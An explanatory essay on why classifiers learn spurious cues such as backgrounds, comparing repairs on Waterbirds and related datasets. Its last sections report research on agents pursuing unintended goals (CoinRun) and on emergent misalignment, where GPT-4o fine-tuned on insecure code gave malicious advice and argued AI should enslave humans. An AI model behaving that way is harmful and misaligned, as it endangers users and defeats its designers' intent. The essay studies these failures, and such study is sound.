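The table shows the results that Kirichenko and colleagues list. Validation pictures are a separate set that researchers use to choose settings, such as how long to train. CelebA is the blond-hair task from the optimiser comparison.

| Method | Pictures that need group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
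| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% |
| Balanced subset | training and validation | 89.1% | not listed | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% |

Every repair with a listed average accuracy lowered it on Waterbirds by about four or five points. That average weights the groups by their shares of the training set, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so a network that stops using the background loses a cue that usually helps.

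Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues devised their example of cows and camels, uses information about where each photograph came from. Suppose that grass indicates a cow 95% of the time in one region's photographs and 99% of the time in another's, while the animal's shape is equally reliable in both. IRM looks for internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every region, which should favour shape over grass. Aubin and colleagues, who include three of IRM's four creators, tested it on a simple, artificial version of the cow and camel problem with three such regions, but IRM got 42% to 50% of the test examples wrong, slightly more than ordinary training did. They explain that a classifier can sometimes fit the training data using the background alone, and a penalty based on training error may then accept it. IRM did come close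 to the best possible result on another of their problems, which involved predicting a number.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on a waterbird in a forest may never have learned to detect the features of waterbirds, or it may detect them but give them too little weight in its final sum. Kirichenko and colleagues tested which explanation was right by changing only the weights in that sum, a method they call deep feature reweighting.

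"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, on the unbalanced pictures. It then replaces only the last layer, fitting a new one by logistic regression to a small set of pictures in which all the groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, this set was drawn from the validation pictures, and the final weights are the average of ten fits on different balanced subsets.

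This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so they must already have been extracting enough information about the birds. The network's main fault was therefore how it weighted this information.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on versions of the training set in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They then tested these networks, without retraining them, on birds against a plain grey background.

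| Background matches the bird in training | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

When the background was removed, the three networks recognised birds almost equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background can therefore outweigh a correctly recognised bird, much as colour outweighs the animal in the two-cue model.

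These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so ordinary training on the biased Waterbirds pictures may have preserved the bird features rather than created them. The evidence from networks without this earlier training is more mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on stacked images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. Even then, a new last layer could identify the lower picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. If it was a car or a truck, the new layer could do this only when some of the training images broke the correlation. When 1% of them did, its accuracy came close to that of a network trained on the vehicles alone.

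Given these results, a network in the earlier stacked-image experiments may have encoded some information about the vehicles even when swapping them didn't change its answers. The unchanged answers showed only that the network didn't use the vehicles.

The balanced pictures also have to be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training pictures gave significantly worse results than using held-out ones. The network has probably memorised the exceptions in its training set, so a new last layer can classify them without relying on general features of the bird.

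Reweighting has limits even when the features exist. When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, an ImageNet network usually goes by texture and follows the shape in only 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this share to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures with the original textures removed. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network can discard important information before the last layer. They fitted a classifier to features selected from all the layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

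The main Waterbirds result has held up. In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer measured 90.7% for last-layer retraining. Group DRO reached 82.2% in the same comparison, compared with 91.4% in the earlier table. They used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, whereas earlier researchers had tuned for accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO's higher figure may therefore depend partly on having group labels in the validation set as well as the training set.

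### Replacing group labels with an assumption

Labelling backgrounds takes work, and a designer who hasn't noticed a shortcut doesn't know what to label. Several recent methods do without these labels by assuming something about what an unwanted cue looks like.

Whitening depends on a strong signal. The last layer of a network receives hundreds of numbers for each picture, and some combinations of them vary much more between pictures than others. A classifier that keeps its weights small favours the combinations that vary most, because a small weight on them produces a large margin. Whitening recombines and rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.

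Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how this changes the max-margin solution. If λₖ is the variance in direction k and vₖ measures how much the classifier relies on that direction, the solution minimises

Σ vₖ² / λₖ before whitening, and Σ vₖ² after it

subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Before whitening, relying on a direction with a variance of 1 costs nine times as much as relying equally on one with a variance of 9. After whitening, the costs are equal.

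Holstege and colleagues proved that whitening removes the fault in the artificial problem of Puli and colleagues, where the classifier learned a large shortcut and memorised the exceptions. After whitening, the max-margin classifier uses only the intended cue if it has fewer weights than there are training examples. The proof requires some exceptions in the training data, because two cues that always match vary together along a single direction, and whitening can't separate them.

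On Waterbirds, whitening the features before fitting a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Scaling each feature separately, without removing the correlations between features, worked much worse. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no clear difference on MultiNLI, where the unintended cue is negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple cue as they define it, and that a classifier may sometimes need it.

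Fazla and Hashemi assume instead that the network learns the unwanted cue first. They train one network with extra weight on the examples that are already easiest for it, which strengthens its reliance on the background. They then train a second network to learn what the first one missed. They use the two networks' losses to select a tenth of the training pictures, favouring those that were hard for the first network. Ordinary training on this selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, almost as high as the 92.7% from a tenth balanced with group labels. This is good evidence that a network learns the Waterbirds background early enough for its losses to reveal most of the exceptions.

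The same procedure would do harm if the first cue were the intended one. If the green rule were correct and the 50 exceptions were labelling mistakes, emphasising the exceptions would teach the network the mistakes.

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) change each picture slightly so that a trained classifier gives it a randomly chosen label, while keeping the picture plausible for that label. They then train a new network on the altered pictures with the chosen labels. On the original Waterbirds pictures, the new network had a worst-group accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training. In other studies, ordinary training alone reached 74.9% or 81.2%, which makes this improvement less impressive.

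### How well ordinary training can do

Reported worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% (Sagawa and colleagues) to 81.2% (Fazla and Hashemi, who weighted the two kinds of bird equally). This difference is larger than the gain from many repairs, so a repair can look much better than it is when compared with a poorly tuned baseline.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite Idrissi and colleagues, who found that well-tuned subsampling or reweighting of the data, though simple, can compete with more complicated, specialised training methods.

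The standard repairs hardly help on some other datasets. Fazla and Hashemi tested several on MetaShift, a collection for studying the effect of context. Worst-group accuracy was 73.2% with ordinary class-balanced training, 74.1% with group DRO and 75.2% with last-layer retraining, differences no larger than the variation between runs. On UrbanCars, however, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 71.3%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 77.5%.

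Roder and Schweighofer found cases where the repairs lowered accuracy on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In one version, each breed appears in two settings during training, and the test swaps the pairs of settings between breeds. At the hardest level, worst-group accuracy was 51.3% for ordinary training, 47.1% for group DRO and 39.1% for last-layer retraining. Unlike Waterbirds, this training set had no pictures that matched the test combinations.

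### When no photograph breaks the pattern

Two designers could have the same 1,000 photographs, 500 of sheep on grass and 500 with neither sheep nor grass. One wants a sheep detector and the other a meadow detector, but both label the same 500 photographs 1, so their training data is identical. The two designers need opposite answers for a sheep on sand or an empty meadow. Any classifier that labels 90% of such photographs correctly for one designer therefore labels 10% correctly for the other.

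This argument applies to any network, loss or optimiser that uses only the photographs and their labels. A preference for complex cues over simple ones would help the first designer but hurt the second. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes a similar argument about in-distribution tests, which a classifier passes whether it relies on the animal or the background.

Roder and Schweighofer tested the repairs on Waterbirds, training with and without the 240 mismatched pictures.

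| Method | Worst group, with mismatched pictures | Worst group, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Automated background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining did worse than no repair at all when the retraining data had no exceptions to the correlation between bird and background. The bird features were probably still in the network, since Kirichenko and colleagues' networks recognised birds on grey backgrounds after training with a perfect correlation. But the retraining data had no examples that would make the new last layer rely more on those features than on the background.

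In Roder and Schweighofer's own method, automated background swapping, people supply the missing information in another form, by showing which part of the picture matters, so nobody has to find a real waterbird in a forest. They mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 pictures, and a detector learns from these to find the birds in the rest. A second program fills the holes left where the birds were cut out. The method then pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

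The quality of the filled-in scenery made little difference, and simple methods such as scrambling the pixels lowered accuracy by only about two points. How the birds were marked mattered more. Roder and Schweighofer also made labels from the dataset's exact outlines of the birds. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply when these labels included only the squares that a bird filled completely, perhaps because parts of the birds then stayed in the backgrounds.

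Waterbirds is a favourable test for background swapping because its pictures were also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Spawrious is a better guide, since an image generator drew each scene whole. At the hardest level of the version with swapped pairs, the method reached 64.3%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training. Background swapping also can't remove a shortcut that lies in the object itself, such as the tumour property that the Warwick researchers studied.

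Varying the training pictures without knowing which part matters did not work. Roder and Schweighofer tried strong random colour changes and mixtures of different pictures, and worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9% when the training pictures included no exceptions. Pasting in objects at random, as in the training methods that Gairola and colleagues compared, differs because it uses the objects' known outlines.

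A written instruction can also supply the information. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% on Waterbirds, with no training on that dataset, when prompted to ignore the background. It did much worse without that instruction.

### Training several rules and asking which was meant

If the labelled photographs fit two rules, a program can learn both and ask a person to choose. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains a network with two or more last layers, called heads, which share the earlier layers. Every head has to classify the labelled photographs correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled photographs from the conditions where the classifier will be used, and training pushes their answers on these to be statistically independent. It does so by reducing their mutual information:

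I = Σ p(a, b) × ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs on which the first head outputs a and the second outputs b. Suppose there are 100 of these photographs, 25 for each combination of sheep or no sheep and grass or no grass. Two heads that both detect grass always agree, and their mutual information is 0.69. If one head detects grass and the other detects sheep, they agree on half the photographs and their mutual information is zero, so training favours this pair.

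The program then selects the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them. One labeled photograph of a sheep on sand would be enough to choose between the grass head and the animal head. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, but in some experiments one was enough. In tests where the unintended cue always matched the training labels, DivDis with four new labels did better than two methods that trained the network further on 128.

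The result depends on how often the two cues conflict in the unlabelled photographs. If they conflict in only 5 of the 100, the grass head and the animal head agree on 95, and their mutual information is 0.49. Training then pushes the heads away from the two rules the designer would recognise, grass and animal. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains models to disagree with one another as much as possible, which works best when the cues conflict in every unlabelled photograph.

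*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ACE, meant to avoid this problem. ACE needs only a minimum estimate of how often the cues conflict. If the estimate is 10%, ACE trains the heads to disagree confidently on the tenth of the unlabelled examples where they are already closest to disagreeing, and leaves the rest alone. On six image and text datasets, the version that assumed at least 10% did best when the cues conflicted in 10% of cases. A version that assumed at least 50% did best when that was true and poorly when conflicts were rarer. The designer therefore still has to know something about how often the cues conflict in the new photographs. A person also still has to choose between the rules.

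Aligned AI, where ACE researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman work, had earlier demonstrated the idea by recreating the tank story. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and further trained a version of CLIP on them. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly but often failed on unlabelled pictures in which brightness was a less reliable cue. The company's program then produced a second classifier and showed the pictures on which the two disagreed most. Leask and colleagues write that the two most extreme pictures were enough to show that the first classifier had used brightness and the second had detected tanks.

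This was the company's own demonstration of its technology, and the post gives no accuracy figures or details of the method. The researchers also created the bias deliberately, so the demonstration isn't evidence that the original tank failure happened. It does illustrate how little a person may need to examine after a program has found the two rules.

Finding the candidate rules is harder than choosing among them, because a person can't choose a rule that none of the heads has learned. The 2023 analysis *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the best training method depends on the unlabelled data. Using the second-best choice lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on Waterbirds and another image dataset, and training more candidate rules did not solve the problem.

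*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca et al., 2025) replaces the unlabelled photographs with generated ones. It reports that an image generator trained only on pictures with matching cues can, at certain stages of training, produce new combinations of those cues. A program might therefore be able to generate a picture of a sheep on a beach without anyone having photographed one, and use it to separate the two rules. But a designer who wanted a meadow detector would get the same pictures and the same two rules, so someone would still have to decide how to label that picture.

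## What low training loss does and does not show about the intended target

When every sheep in the training photographs stands on grass, a person has to decide how the classifier should label a sheep on a beach, because the photographs and their labels leave the question open. This is one case of a more general argument about low training loss:

1. Many rules fit the training data.
2. The loss does not rank those rules by what the designer meant.
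3. Something other than the loss therefore determines which rule the network learns.
4. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the intended rule.

The argument holds without changes when the unintended cue always matches the label. If there are exceptions, the rules do differ in training loss, but the rule the designer intended doesn't always have the lowest loss.

### Rules that fit equally well

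In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) make the strong claim that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. If the only cues are grass and sheep, and they always appear together in training, four rules give the right answer for every training photograph.

| The rule answers "sheep" if there is | Sheep on a beach | Empty meadow |
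|---|---|---|
| a sheep | sheep | no sheep |
| grass | no sheep | sheep |
| a sheep and grass | no sheep | no sheep |
| a sheep or grass | sheep | sheep |

With five cues that always agree, more than a billion (2³⁰) rules fit the training data. But nearly all are arbitrary lists of cases that no network is likely to learn, so the number alone is poor evidence about real classifiers. The argument needs evidence that the same training procedure can produce networks that behave differently on new kinds of example.

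In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on an in-distribution test.

The paper illustrates the idea with a standard epidemic model. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how many people an infected person infects per day and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. If β is 0.2 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.1 and infections peak at about 15% of the population. If β is 0.6 and D is 2, the growth rate is also 0.1, but infections peak at about 1.5%. Both versions fit the early data, and a closer fit wouldn't show which one is right.

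D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, at 75.9% ± 0.11. Their accuracies differed much more on stress tests, which use out-of-distribution pictures to probe a particular weakness. But the experiment doesn't show that some networks used the background while others used the object, since networks can also differ in how well they cope with, say, a degraded picture.

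### When the loss does rank the rules

If 5% of the photographs break the link between grass and sheep, a rule that uses only grass can't get its training loss below 0.20, as in the example of the 1,000 photographs. A training loss of 0.01 therefore shows that the classifier isn't using grass alone.

Low training loss doesn't rule out a network that uses grass and has memorised the exceptions, as the fully trained Waterbirds network probably had. Loss on new examples is more informative, because memorising the training exceptions doesn't help with them. If loss on a large in-distribution test set is also close to zero, the classifier must be using something besides grass. A held-out set of 200 photographs would contain only about ten exceptions, so a designer would need a larger one to be confident.

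All this assumes that the animal is easy to see. If it isn't, the rule with the lowest possible loss also uses the grass. Suppose that the visible signs of an animal contribute an amount *a* to the score, and that the two cues are independent once we know whether there is a sheep. The best score for data like the training data is then

z = a + 2.94 with grass, and z = a − 2.94 without it

where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). For a large, clear sheep with a = 6, the classifier gives a probability of 0.96 even on a beach. For a distant sheep with a = 1, it gives 0.98 on grass and 0.13 on a beach. A classifier that ignored the ground would give 0.73 in both places, which is better on the beach but means a higher average loss on the training data.

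In this last case, the rule with the lower loss is the wrong one for a designer who wants the classifier to work on beaches. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from such structural mismatches between training and deployment. An underspecified procedure might have returned a model that works in the new conditions and is no less accurate on the test set. With a structural mismatch, a model must lose some accuracy in the old conditions to do well in the new ones.

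### What selects a rule when several fit

Earlier experiments showed that the rule an image network learns depends on the strength and simplicity of a cue, the architecture and sometimes the optimiser. There is newer evidence from language models, and some of it is surprisingly clear.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or work out the structure of the sentence and move the main auxiliary. Both rules gave the right answer for every question in training. They give different answers for sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main one is "does".

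The researchers trained 50 models with different random seeds on each training set, and every model scored 100% on new questions of the kind used in training. Some training sets also included statements that the model only had to repeat. All 50 models failed to learn the structural rule when none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", but most learned it when all of the statements had one. With certain mixtures of the two kinds, the models that settled on a rule scored either 100% or 0% on the questions that separate the rules, depending on the seed. Other models kept switching during training. The training loss was stable and similar for every seed, so it did not reveal these differences.

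The repeated statements contained no information about how to form a question, yet they largely determined which rule the models learned. The result is also a reason to be less pessimistic about ambiguous data. Both rules fitted every training question, but with the right accompanying statements most models learned the intended rule, even though it was more complicated.

A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested many more pairs of cues. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two classes that differed in two ways. For example, one class contained code with Spanish text and the other contained English prose. When the model was then given Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

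The project compared 37 features in 1,326 contests like this one and gave each feature a single number, its strength, as chess ratings do for players. If feature A has strength s_A and feature B has strength s_B, then

average log-odds in favour of A's answer ≈ s_A − s_B

where the average covers the passages on which the two features disagree. When the researchers left out one pair of features and calculated the strengths from the others, they predicted the winner of the missing pair correctly 92.4% of the time. The language of the passage was among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a classifier to detect them.

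These strengths depend on the training method and on how the features are paired. When the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal activations, the ranking was quite different. In a few cases, changing which values went together also changed which feature the model learned. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

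Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards using that feature, just as a written instruction helped Qwen3-VL on Waterbirds. An automated system ran much of the project. The project's author thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

### How much a low loss should change a designer's mind

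Bayes' rule gives the size of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(low loss if the network uses the animal) / P(low loss if it uses grass)

When the animal and the background are perfectly correlated, both kinds of network reach a low loss, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A designer who thought the grass rule was three times as likely as the animal rule before training should still think so afterwards. The low loss shows that the network has learned some rule that predicts the labels, but it isn't evidence for the animal rule over the grass rule.

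Suppose a classifier that relies on the animal would correctly label 95% of sheep on sand, and one that relies on grass would correctly label only 5%. One correct answer on a beach photograph then multiplies by 19 the odds that the classifier relies on the animal rather than the grass, which is stronger evidence on this question than the whole training set provides.

The odds before seeing the training loss also matter, and they need not favour the shortcut. A network that has already learned to recognise many animals may well use the sheep, and tests of trained models mostly found that they relied more on the object than on its surroundings. A designer can have good reasons to trust such a network, but those reasons come from other tests and earlier training, not from low loss on the ambiguous photographs.

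### Is grass the wrong cue?

A critic could object that a classifier should use the grass. Sheep are more common in meadows than on beaches, and a person uses the same knowledge to identify a white blob on a distant hillside. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) make this objection in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, where they argue that research on shortcuts too readily dismisses links between objects and backgrounds as spurious.

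They tested how much accuracy a classifier loses without the background. A detector draws boxes around possible objects, and the classifier labels both the cropped object and the whole picture. Their combined method uses the crop's label if the classifier's confidence in it is high enough relative to its confidence in the whole picture's label, after adjusting for how clearly the box seems to contain an object. Otherwise it uses the whole picture's label. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

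| Test pictures | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and places) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Species of fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

For the fungi, the researchers trained the object-only network on cropped pictures.

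The results on fungi support the objection best. Each species grows in particular surroundings, so the background helps to identify it, although the detector also had more trouble finding fungi than other objects. On ImageNet, removing the background made almost no difference to ConvNeXt. SigLIP2, a vision-language model, lost 5 points there, but Janouskova and colleagues suggest that badly placed boxes may have hurt it more. The background therefore did help in these familiar conditions, but mostly only slightly, whereas ConvNeXt lost 6 points by using it for animals in rare places and nearly 14 on ObjectNet.

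The objection is still right in principle, because a classifier that ignores grass will make more mistakes on distant sheep if photographs in deployment resemble those in training. Most of the Waterbirds repairs similarly increased errors on photographs like those in training.

Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the classifier is for and where people will use it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. By that definition, the link between the height of the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious, because the moon causes both. But the link is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that someone could use it to predict the tides.

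Machine-learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. Bell and Wang found it in only 12 of the 287 papers they examined. Many more papers objected to a cue because it doesn't generalise to new data (126 papers), isn't relevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80) or isn't what a person would use (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

Bell and Wang also criticise the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, which is that it fails to generalise to new data. Papers seldom specify *which* new data. No cue works in all conditions, so requiring cues to always generalise would make every correlation spurious. Relying on grass matters little to a farmer who counts sheep with a fixed camera over one pasture, but it is a fault in a service that labels anyone's holiday photographs.

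The claim that a classifier learned a spurious correlation is incomplete until someone names the conditions in which the correlation doesn't hold. Even so, low training loss doesn't show that the classifier succeeded. Using grass to identify sheep is rational only if the two will continue to appear together, and the loss on photographs from the old conditions can't show that they will.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

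Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, extend the argument from classifiers to agents. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the study that included the yellow line and the gem, demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the game's only reward, 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same actions.

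The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, reports that an agent trained in this way picked up the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A coin often lies on the way to the end of a level, so an agent can collect many coins without aiming for them.

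Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a simple breakdown by asking whether the agent's path is more likely if it is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed policy with no goal. An agent counts as misgeneralising its goal if its reward is low but pursuing a goal better explains its path. In a small grid world, one policy went to where the target used to be, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

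Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably. But in another experiment, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, the agent still headed for the top right corner even when the cheese's position varied slightly around that corner during training. It stopped relying on location only after the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

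In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe another case in which the training data did contain the necessary information. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. Shields gave no reward but protected it from the monsters. They trained the agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always nearby, then tested it in 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, didn't do this.

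*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of the argument as a lemma. If training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### How this differs from a faulty reward

An agent can also do the wrong thing because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. If CoinRun had rewarded reaching the right-hand wall, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned the full reward. In the actual experiment the reward was correct, and an agent that missed the coin earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by whether the unwanted behaviour scores well, as it does under a faulty reward, or badly, as it does in goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*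 (2025) adds that both faults can occur in the same system.

By this test, the sheep failure resembles goal misgeneralisation. The loss would heavily penalise the green rule on a correctly labelled photograph of a sheep on a beach, but the training set contained too few such photographs, or none. If the labellers had marked every empty meadow as "sheep", the fault would lie in the labels instead.

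The comparison has other weaknesses. A classifier that misses the sheep has failed at its only task, whereas the CoinRun agent still performs a complicated series of actions well, but for the wrong purpose. Competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than incompetence. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, then replaced the expert with a guide that went in the wrong order. The agent followed the guide and lost more and more reward, while an agent that acted at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1. A shortcut can also make a classifier do worse than chance, but its mistakes are separate wrong labels that don't build on one another.

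It is also less clear whether a classifier lacks an ability or fails to use it. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little further tuning makes it perform the task well. Under that definition, the Waterbirds networks could recognise birds in the wrong surroundings, because Kirichenko and colleagues made them do so by retraining only the last layer. This makes the classifier look more like the agent, but calling its use of the background a "goal" would add little to the description.

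It is also not always obvious what goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent's behaviour at first fitted two goals equally well, reaching the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had probably learned to move right.

### Narrow training and broad behaviour in language models

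Training can change a language model far more than the examples require. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans.

At least two rules fit such examples: "write insecure code" and "behave like a malicious assistant". *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes every example as combining a task with a persona, the kind of character who would give that answer. The model cannot separate the two from the examples alone. A persona can affect answers on any subject, so learning it changes much more than the code.

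A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. When they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was still insecure, but it no longer suggested a malicious author.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looked for the persona inside a model and found a small set of directions in its activations that existed before the additional training and were common to four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without further training, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that what a model has already learned helps determine which rule it takes from new examples.

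When the same study spread a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects, broad misalignment increased. This would be expected if the model learns what the examples have in common, but not if it learns a separate bad habit for each subject, since it had fewer examples of each. More varied training helped with coins and cheese because it broke the link with the unintended cue, but here every additional subject came with the same persona, so the variety strengthened the unintended rule.
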